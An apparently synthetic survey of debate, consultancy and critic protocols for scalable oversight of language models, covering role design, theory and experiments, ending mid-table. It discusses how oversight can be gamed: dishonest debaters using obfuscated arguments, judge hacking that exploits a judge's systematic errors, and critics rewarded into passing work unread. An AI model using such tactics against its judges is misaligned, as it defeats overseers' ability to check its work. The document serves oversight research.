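# Role separation in debate and critique between language models

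## What the roles are and how a protocol keeps them apart

Role separation means giving several language models different jobs in one procedure and keeping those jobs apart. In a simple arrangement, one model answers a question, another looks for faults in the answer, and a third reads both and decides. The protocol is the set of rules for when each participant contributes, what it may read, and who makes the final decision.

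Researchers build such protocols partly to improve accuracy, because a second reader may catch what the writer missed. They also build them for oversight. Models already do some work that their supervisors cannot easily check, so the supervisors need help telling a correct answer from a persuasive one. This problem is called scalable oversight, and debate between models has been a candidate solution since Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018.

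Five roles recur in this work.

| Role | Sees | Writes | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The problem | An answer and a case for it | Which answer to put forward |
| Debater | The problem, its own side, earlier speeches | Arguments for its side and against the opponent's | Often nothing: the experimenter assigns the side |
| Critic | The problem and the proposer's answer | Faults, or a statement that it agrees | Whether to object |
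| Consultant | The problem and any questions from the judge | Arguments for one answer, with no opponent | In some versions, which answer to argue for |
| Judge | The exchange, and usually the whole problem | A verdict, sometimes questions | The outcome |

The main difference between a debater and a critic is that the critic can choose its side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used the older form. It took questions with two possible answers and assigned one to each of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argued for three rounds before a judge. One of them therefore had to defend a wrong answer, whatever the model would have said on its own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer writes its own solution, the critic says whether it agrees, and the judge rules on the proposer's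 solution, so the proposer and critic can take the same side and both lose if the judge rules against them.

The consultant argues to the judge without an opponent, so comparing the same judge's performance with a consultant and with similar speakers in a debate shows whether an opponent helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. In the early versions, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the model argues for the answer it would choose itself. The claim that debate beat consultancy is much stronger when the consultancy is open than when the answer is assigned.

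### Judged debate and peer debate

"Debate" refers to two families of protocol with different purposes. In judged debate, the speakers address a judge, usually a weaker model or a person, and the experimenter measures how often the judge is right. In peer debate, the models read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle on a final answer by vote, by consensus or through a summarising model. The experimenter measures the accuracy of that answer, and no participant needs to be weaker than the others. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. both specify which kind they mean.

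A result about peer debate can easily be mistaken for evidence about judged debate, and vice versa. Kenton and colleagues mention a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate on reasoning tasks did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. This is evidence against peer debate as a way to get better answers, but it doesn't show whether a weak judge chooses better after hearing two strong debaters. Some of the best-known gains in judged debate come from reading tests in which the debaters quote from a passage the judge cannot see. Those quotes would not help a group of equal models that all have the passage already.

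*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, July 2026) surveys 141 papers on peer debate, which contain 151 distinct designs. Its last search dates from July 2025, so it is about a year behind the field. A separate judge appears in 38.4% of the designs, a summariser in 21.9%, a leader or moderator in 17.2%, a verifier (an agent that checks facts or tests code) in 6.0%, and an editor in 3.3%. The figure for verifiers is strikingly low, given how often people justify these systems as a way of catching errors. The survey excludes one-way feedback, so it does not cover a plain sequence of answer, critique and verdict.

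A judge in this survey is an agent that produces the final decision. It may well be another copy of the model that did the arguing, so a system with a judge is not necessarily a test of oversight. Some designs also give one agent several roles, such as judge and summariser, or leader, summariser and judge. Motger and colleagues give examples of these combinations but do not count them, so their survey does not show how common they are.

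### Five ways to keep roles apart

A protocol can separate its participants by giving them different instructions, information, model weights (the learned numbers that distinguish one model from another), rewards, or authority over the final answer. Most real systems use only some of these.

The easiest way to separate roles is to give each model different instructions. The designer writes "you are the critic" in one prompt and "you are the proposer" in another, and may add a personality or a position to defend. Whether this changes how the models behave has to be tested. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked candidate models to speak as the "Negative" side, whose job was to refute an "Affirmative" side that had got a geometry question wrong. One candidate took the role in name only, saying that as the negative side it agreed with the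 affirmative, and endorsed the wrong option. Another candidate with the same role disagreed, explained where the reasoning had failed and gave the right answer.

The label in the prompt is poor evidence that a model is playing a role, so one has to look at its outputs, and what to look for depends on the role. A debater with an assigned side breaks its role whenever it concedes that side. A critic that is free to agree does its job when it agrees with a correct answer, but only someone who knows the correct answer can tell whether the critic is doing its job or approving answers without checking them.

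Separation by information controls what each participant can read. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, only the speakers had the article, and the judge saw extracts that a tool had matched against the source. The debaters also wrote private reasoning that the judge never saw, and by default they spoke simultaneously, so neither could adapt to what the other said in the same round. In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic must commit to "agree" or "disagree" before either side makes a speech. Peer debate designs mostly share information instead. Motger and colleagues found that 72.2% of designs send every message to every agent (including two-agent debates, where there is little alternative) and that 86.1% pass messages on word for word.

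Protocols also hide information to make the judge weaker than the speakers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes two other ways to create this gap: using a more capable model for the speakers, or giving them tools that the judge lacks.

Most designs run every role on the same base model instead of giving roles different weights. In the July 2026 survey, 81.5% of designs did so and 27.8% mixed models; the figures overlap because some designs appear in both forms. A protocol that uses two models may still run several roles on one of them. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, used the larger Qwen3.5-122B as both proposer and critic and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, so only the instructions and the available information separated the proposer from the critic.

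Mixing models does not always help, either. Zhang and colleagues ran a debate with an affirmative side, a negative side and a moderating judge on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. With Claude 3.5 in every role, the system answered 54.24% correctly. Three random assignments of three different models to the roles scored 50.67%, 52.23% and 55.58%, so two of the three did worse than Claude alone. Reassigning the roles for each question, after the candidates had scored one another's trial speeches, raised accuracy to 59.15%. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, because every candidate drafts a speech for every role and then grades all the drafts. The models are also old now. Still, the fit between model and role seems to have mattered more than using a variety of models.

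Training separates roles when it rewards the participants for different things, for example the proposer for a correct answer and the critic for finding a real fault. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained their speakers on the judge's verdicts, so their experiments described winning in the prompt but did not reinforce it through weight updates.

Roles also differ in their authority over the final answer. In judged debate, the judge decides. In the survey, the group settles the answer collectively in 52.3% of designs and a judge does so in 39.1%, while 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge when the group cannot agree. In systems that draft and revise, the proposer often decides whether to change anything after the critic objects, so the critic only advises, however severe its instructions.

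### A program with a hidden bug

Elasky and colleagues reproduce a case small enough to follow by hand. A programming-competition problem asks for the number of grid points that one has to block, given a whole number n. When n is 0, blocking a single point, the origin, is enough, so the right output is 1. The proposer submitted a program equivalent to this one and argued that it was correct:

```
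m = 1
while m < n:
    m = 2 * m
print(4 * m)
```

The critic has to find out whether the work it reviews fails anywhere, and if so, where. These are separate tasks, as *VIBEPASS* (2026) points out in its tests of code-writing models, where a model must first judge that a program is faulty and then produce an input that exposes the fault. Some protocols remove the first task. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), the model learns from the prompt that the code is wrong and only has to produce a valid input on which the code fails. A critic that is allowed to agree must judge for itself whether there is a fault.

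Here the critic disagreed, and in its last speech it named the input n = 0. This is far more useful than "the program mishandles edge cases", because the judge can test it without trusting the critic. *AnyPoC* (2026) makes the same point about bug reports from language models in general. Such reports are often false alarms, and an executable case takes much less effort to verify than a written hypothesis.

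The judge can now check the program almost mechanically by setting n to 0. The variable m starts at 1, and the loop runs only while m is smaller than n, so it never runs. The program prints 4 × 1 = 4. The right answer is 1, so the judge should reject the program. The critic wrongly claimed that the program prints 0, but a judge who does the check will still find the true output and reach the right verdict.

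In the actual transcript, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did not do this. It made a table of test values in which the row for 0 relied on a special case that the program does not contain, declared the critic mistaken, and passed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Every role was filled and the transcript contained the decisive evidence, but the result was still a false acceptance, meaning a wrong answer that a critic or judge passes as correct.

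Another transcript from the same work went better. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then judged the program correct. After the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the same judge derived it independently and worked through a tree with three nodes, where the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge then rejected the program because it would have accepted requests for 3 or 4, which no three-node tree can meet.

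Judges should not simply defer to critics. In a third case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped the step that updates a counter after each pass, and reported an output of −1 when the program gives 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. Only a judge who works through the code can tell this objection from the valid one about n = 0.

### What happens when the separation goes

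A critic that has read the proposer's reasoning may test only the cases the proposer tested. For example, if the proposer's notes consider only n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the critic may never try 0. Elasky and colleagues show a similar effect in a judge. After hearing only one side on a grid puzzle, the judge checked only cells that the speaker had already checked, and passed a grid with 165 wrong cells.

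Direct evidence that a fresh session improves review is limited. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh one. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% for a fresh session, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. Only the difference between the fresh review and the second review was statistically significant. The data are also shaky. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and the remaining same-model records contain no raw output. On this evidence, a second review in the same session is a bad idea,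 but the benefit of a fresh critic over a single self-review remains unproven.

The protocol should also not hide too much from the critic. Without the problem statement, a critic could trace the grid program perfectly, get 4, and be unable to detect that the answer should be 1. The critic needs the task and the proposer's answer, but not the proposer's reasoning.

When one model plays every role, it may overlook zero when writing the program and again when reviewing it (researchers call these correlated errors). *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a different problem with self-review, using a pipeline in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises. Self-review caught more errors than any other arrangement but brought no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the answers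 that were already right. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

It also matters who has the final say. Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, and this did little damage only because the answering model, not the reviewer, made the final decision. The answering model returned the identical answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong answer in the other three.

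It is hard to say whether the outside reviewer did better because it was different or because it was more capable. The results in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) have the same ambiguity. One review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may be due entirely to using a better reviewer.

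Finally, suppose training gives the critic a point for every program it passes. It will learn to pass the grid program, and an instruction to be sceptical won't prevent that for long. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts can cause a similar problem, though less obviously. If 80% of the programs are correct and each correct verdict earns a point, a critic that passes everything unread averages 0.8 points per program, and one that rejects everything unread averages 0.2. Careful reading could earn more, but if it is difficult or takes a lot of computation, training can easily settle on passing everything unread.

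*PROVE* (2026) proposes tying an agent's reward for judging another agent's work to verified evidence, which exists only when the environment has confirmed that the reviewer received the other agent's complete, unaltered log. Without that evidence, rejecting the work always earns a higher reward than accepting it, even if the reviewer correctly guesses that the work is fine. When the evidence exists, the reviewer is still rewarded for accepting work that checks out, which discourages it from rejecting everything.

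## Theory: why opposed roles should help a weaker judge

The theory of judged debate starts with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a game for training AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training, the agents can answer questions without debating, and the hope is that they have learned to give answers that would survive a debate.

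The agents choose their own sides and may both give the same answer, so experiments that assign the sides, such as those of Kenton and colleagues, change the rules of the game. Irving and colleagues also fixed an honest player and a liar in their experiment, because if the honest player beats every liar, an agent that is free to choose will do better by being honest.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at first the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February, because the debate follows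 a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii during the debate, she loses, because Bali was a good enough response to her original answer.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the first false one, while the opponent only has to refute one of them. Suppose the players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar says the green patch is a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that a blade of grass would also show green just above or below that spot. Each player may reveal one pixel, which neither can fake, so the liar soon runs out of explanations. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting, and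 it may well be false in some.

### Narrowing a dispute over a sum

The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob can both read this list, but the judge can look up only one entry:

14, 3, 27, 9, 31, 6, 18, 12

The true total is 120, but Alice claims 130. Whenever Bob disputes a total, Alice has to split it in two, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to that total.

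| Round | Total in dispute | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight entries: 130 | First four 53, last four 77 | The last four |
| 2 | The last four: 77 | First pair 37, second pair 40 | The second pair |
| 3 | The second pair: 40 | Seventh entry 18, eighth entry 22 | The eighth entry |

The judge looks up the eighth entry and finds 12, so Alice loses. The judge has done three additions and one look-up. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of about a million entries takes 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle how many primes lie below a very large number, where the judge only has to check whether one number is prime at the end.

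If Alice had said 120, Bob could still have objected, but her figure for every half he picked would have been right, and the look-up would have confirmed it. Her best opening is therefore to tell the truth. Bob's reward also matters, because if he shared in Alice's winnings, his best move would be to let 130 stand, and the judge would never learn of the mistake.

Alice must also stick to her figures. If she could move the false 10 into the first half whenever Bob attacked the second, he could never expose the error. Irving and colleagues tested how much this kind of commitment helps in an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit, and it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. An honest player and a liar then took turns choosing the pixels, both using a search algorithm with full access to the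 judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%.

### What a second debater adds in principle

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with complexity classes, which rank problems by difficulty. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a judge can settle alone form the class P.

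With one prover, the judge receives a piece of evidence x from the prover. The answer to a question q is yes if some x makes the judge accept, written ∃x H(q, x). These problems form the class NP. One example is whether a number has a divisor between 1,000 and 2,000, because the judge can check a proposed divisor with a single division. A prover who proposes a move in Go helps the judge much less, because the move's value depends on every possible reply.

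An opponent can supply the replies. With one reply y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins if she has a statement that holds up against any reply from Bob. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score after two strong players have finished.

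Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. A classic theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover is enough for all of PSPACE, not just NP, if the judge can ask it random questions. But the proof's method depends on the exact procedure the judge uses to decide. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, doubt that the method could carry over to human judges, because it would require reading the code behind human judgement. The case for a second debater is therefore strongest when the judge is a black box, meaning it can answer questions but its workings can't be inspected.

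### Errors that nobody can find

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which hides the difficulty of finding an error. In the dispute over the sum, Bob knew which half was wrong because he could add up both. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people played the game before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers had changed the rules to deal with other problems, but *Debate update* offered no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

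Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 8,051 is prime. She supports this with three smaller claims: it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. (She can stop there because any larger divisor would be paired with a smaller one.) Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing a divisor, so Bob may know that one of the three claims is false without knowing which. With a number this small, he can try the candidates and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051. With a number several hundred digits long, neither he nor Alice can find a divisor, but only Bob needs one. He has to pick a range to dispute, he will almost certainly dispute a true claim, and the judge will side with Alice.

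The judge can't avoid this problem by siding with Bob whenever he says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long argument, however sound. For arguments like these, refuting a lie takes far more work than telling it, but the 2018 game works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling it.

### Replies that change what each role does

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which restricts the arguments Alice may use. She must carry out a complete computation step by step, including the points where it relies on a human judgement. Bob stops her at a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. Bob can find the fault because checking all the steps takes about as much work as doing them. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer,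 and Bob's is one minus that probability. The theorem guarantees the higher expected payoff to whichever debater defends the correct answer, even if that debater can do little more work than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is.

The drawback is that somebody has to go through the whole computation. Suppose a claim rests on 99 smaller claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99. The bottom level then has 970,299 claims, and Alice has to work through all of them, even though the judge may need to look at only one.

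*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) returns to debates in which the debaters break arguments down as they go, and gives the two debaters unequal roles. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states a probability for each and no longer has to name the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

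To see why this helps, suppose that Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and that neither debater can find it. Bob gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true. Alice wants to pick one that he has misjudged, but since she can't find the false one, she can beat his estimates only by luck. Bob's probabilities are computationally indistinguishable from the true answers, meaning that no test Alice has the computing power to run can tell them apart. Not knowing where the flaw is, which didn't hurt Alice before, now prevents her from winning.

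The guarantee also assumes stability, meaning that Alice can find an argument that still holds when the probabilities are slightly off. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true is not stable. The verdict then depends on the difference between 99% and 100%, and Bob's probabilities for an honest argument may look just like those for a dishonest one. The theorem therefore does not cover questions for which an honest prover's only argument is a long chain of necessary steps.

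Li and colleagues point out that, even for stable questions, the theorem guarantees honesty on average over a range of questions, not on each one. It gives Bob a winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Li and colleagues expect training to be much less stable for this type of equilibrium than for one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

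Their own protocol has that stronger property, covers the same class of questions, and gives Bob a simpler job. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on some question support her claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, and his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. He doesn't need to know beforehand which papers those are. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one mistake would change the answer, and Bob would have to check all 50. He may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once.

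Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Bob assigns weights to the sub-claims so that every set of errors big enough to change the answer has a combined weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that makes this possible. If he then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he hits an error with probability at least 1/ρ. ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the 50-out-of-99 majority, and n for a claim that needs all of its n parts to be true.

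Over d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4 this is 1 in 64, so running the debate 300 times would expose Alice more than 99% of the time. That takes many human judgements, but far fewer than 970,299. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs roughly ρᵈ queries, counting Bob's own, so none can do fundamentally better than this one.

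The result is discouraging for the long sum. Each total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2, and after 20 rounds a Bob who picks halves at random has one chance in 1,048,576 of reaching the false entry. The short debate worked only because Bob could add. The problem is worse for software, because the claim that a program works for every input fails if a single input breaks it. A random audit would rarely test n = 0 in the grid program described earlier. Someone has to find that input, and these protocols don't provide a way to do it.

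Bob began in 2018 as an equal who had to find the lie, but in the protocol of Li and colleagues he is closer to an auditor who understands how the argument fits together and samples from it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes him and studies protocols with a single prover for computations that rely on human judgement. Li and colleagues describe protocols of this type, by Chen and colleagues, that work if the answer would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. So an opponent may be convenient but not strictly necessary for questions with robust arguments.

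### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob either accepts or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. Naming one step out of s takes about log₂ s bits, so the judge reads only about log₂ s + 3 bits, even if the transcript is enormous.

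From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each input length. They conclude that the judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum they prove for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Their upper bound grows with the length of the computation, reaching 23 queries for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Both are still tiny, and letting the judge inspect bits at random would hardly reduce them.

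These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't address obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when debaters have limited computing power or the judge is itself an opaque language model, and whether debates between real models follow the logarithmic pattern. A bit in a proof is also much simpler than a sentence in a debate, which may make sense only in context.

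### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has always answered the last small question correctly. Suppose the judge instead misreads one entry in a thousand. A list of a million entries then has about a thousand places where a false figure would pass, and if Alice knows them, she can put her false 10 in any of them. The judge's 99.9% accuracy doesn't stop her, because she decides where the debate ends. Judge hacking is when a trained model wins by exploiting such mistakes.

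Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes random errors, which average out if the judge is asked often enough, from systematic errors, which do not. The protocol therefore has to remain safe even when the judge is reliably wrong on some small share ε of questions. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment, given that many of the questions have no independent source of truth. This is a serious objection, because measuring ε requires knowing which of the judge's answers are wrong.

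*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes rather than just add to them. The learner's only feedback is the verdict on one-turn debates. For one specially constructed family of problems, it can keep its mistakes to at most d if all the verdicts are right. If an adversary may flip k of the verdicts, any learner's expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d.

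Several judges may do better than one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote as a remedy for judges who believe whatever fits their existing opinions. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. But if all eleven hold the same false belief about a question, the vote will be wrong every time, and adding more judges who share it won't help.

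Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they predict that shared biases will survive majority votes, as happened in that paper's own panels of identical models. They also argue that a jury must be robust in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could steer it towards, and that average accuracy is the wrong standard. They leave open how much weight to give the judges' confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, and whether to mix people with models.

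An opponent who exposes a misleading argument helps only if the judge weighs the exposure properly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted human judges' written reasons for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the sample was small. Judges who mentioned that an argument played on biases were not clearly more or less accurate than those who didn't.

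### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) alignment team. The paper lists everything besides the theorems that would have to be true for debate to make a trained system trustworthy.

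UK AISI divides the task into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that training rewards the behaviour the developers actually want. Debate can provide this only when combined with a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and exploration guarantees, meaning grounds for thinking that training has tried the strategies that matter. An honest argument that would win doesn't help if the model never finds it or avoids trying it. Inner alignment means that the trained model actually behaves in the way the reward was meant to encourage. For this, UK AISI's sketch relies on online training, which continues while the system is in use. UK AISI claims success only in low-stakes settings, where no single failure is a disaster.

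Some protocols deal with obfuscation on questions with stable arguments. The quality of human input depends on ε, which Wei Dai doubts anyone can measure. The theorems about debate describe the best strategies but don't guarantee that training will find them. Buhl and her co-authors call the argument "not strong with current techniques." Li and colleagues' protocol has since improved the part about obfuscation, but not the other parts of the argument.

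### What the theorems require of the roles

In all the debate theorems, the players have opposed payoffs. Prompting a model to win doesn't give it a payoff, so whether it defends its position or concedes depends on its instructions and on what its earlier training rewarded. Training debaters against each other can give them opposed payoffs, but the judge's verdicts determine those payoffs, so a wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater.

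The 2018 theorem requires Bob to be able to find the fault in any false claim that Alice could make. Comparable ability looks easier to arrange, since a designer can run both roles on the same model, but it doesn't guarantee this. Two copies of one model can have identical benchmark scores and still make correlated errors. The audit of Li and colleagues requires less of Bob but, as with the grid program, is little use for claims that a single counterexample can overturn.

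Near-optimal play is even harder to assume. The theorems apply when an honest player uses the best available strategy, and they don't cover an honest player who argues badly against a skilful liar. The critic that kept repeating its faulty trace of a correct program played far worse than the theory assumes Bob will.

Most prompted debates also leave out the rules that the proofs depend on. They don't require the proposer to split its claim into parts, stand by each figure, or let the critic choose which part to examine next. Even with such rules, the three rounds that Kenton and colleagues allowed would narrow a list of eight entries to one, but a list of a million only to about 125,000.

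Finally, the judge has to answer the last question correctly. In the grid-program transcript from Elasky and colleagues, the dispute had already narrowed to one input, but the judge still passed the program.

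## Experiments with a judge: does an opponent or critic improve the verdict?

Most experiments on judged debate test debate, consultancy, and a baseline in which the judge answers unaided. Comparing the first two with the baseline shows whether the speakers help at all.

The way consultancy is set up can decide whether debate beats it. Suppose a judge gets 70% of two-option questions right after a debate, and always accepts a consultant's answer. If the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judge scores 50% with consultancy, 20 points below debate. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the judge scores 80%, 10 points above debate. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the published experiments on debate don't generalise to other protocols. According to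 *Confirmation bias* (2025), they object to using assigned-answer consultancy as a benchmark and propose measuring how strongly a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception.

### Passages hidden from the judge

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates, and neither made human judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the whole passage but hid it from the judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

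Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with language models as the debaters. *debate simulation*, a project page on a personal website, reports that their model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and their human judges 88%, compared with 60%. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants got stronger. *Confirmation bias* attributes this to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants, which lowers accuracy when half the consultants are defending a wrong answer.

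A model judge that scores 48% on two-option questions is guessing, because it hasn't read the passage. Debaters who quote the passage give the judge facts it lacks, which may account for much of the gain. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. María Victoria Carro and colleagues summarise the outcome in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, saying that debate did not consistently beat the judge's own direct answers and could lower accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model.

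By the end of 2024, debate had worked well for conveying evidence that the judge couldn't see directly. It was much less clear whether debate also helped a judge check work that was already in full view.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case in May 2026. They used 976 programming-competition problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and reproduce a hidden target grid exactly. Tests or the target grid showed whether each answer was right, so the researchers could check every verdict.

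The judge always saw the problem and the proposer's answer. In the barest format it saw nothing else. In open consultancy it also read two rounds of the proposer defending its answer. In a short debate it also read the critic's opening statement, and in a full debate it read that statement plus two rounds of speeches from both sides. The initial answer stayed the same across formats, so any difference in the verdicts came from what the judge read afterwards.

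Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the answers are right. Suppose a judge is given 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong. If it passes them all without reading them, its accuracy is 75%. A judge that passes 60 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is also 75% accurate, but it is much more useful as a reviewer.

Macro-F1 distinguishes these two judges. The F1 score for each kind of answer is 2h / (2h + e), where h is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly and e is the total number of mistaken verdicts across both kinds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores.

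| Judge | F1 for right answers | F1 for wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 150/175 = 0.86 | 0/25 = 0 | 0.43 |
| Checks the work | 120/145 = 0.83 | 30/55 = 0.55 | 0.69 |

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of stronger speakers with a weaker judge. The percentages in brackets are the share of problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
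|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.615 | 0.773 |
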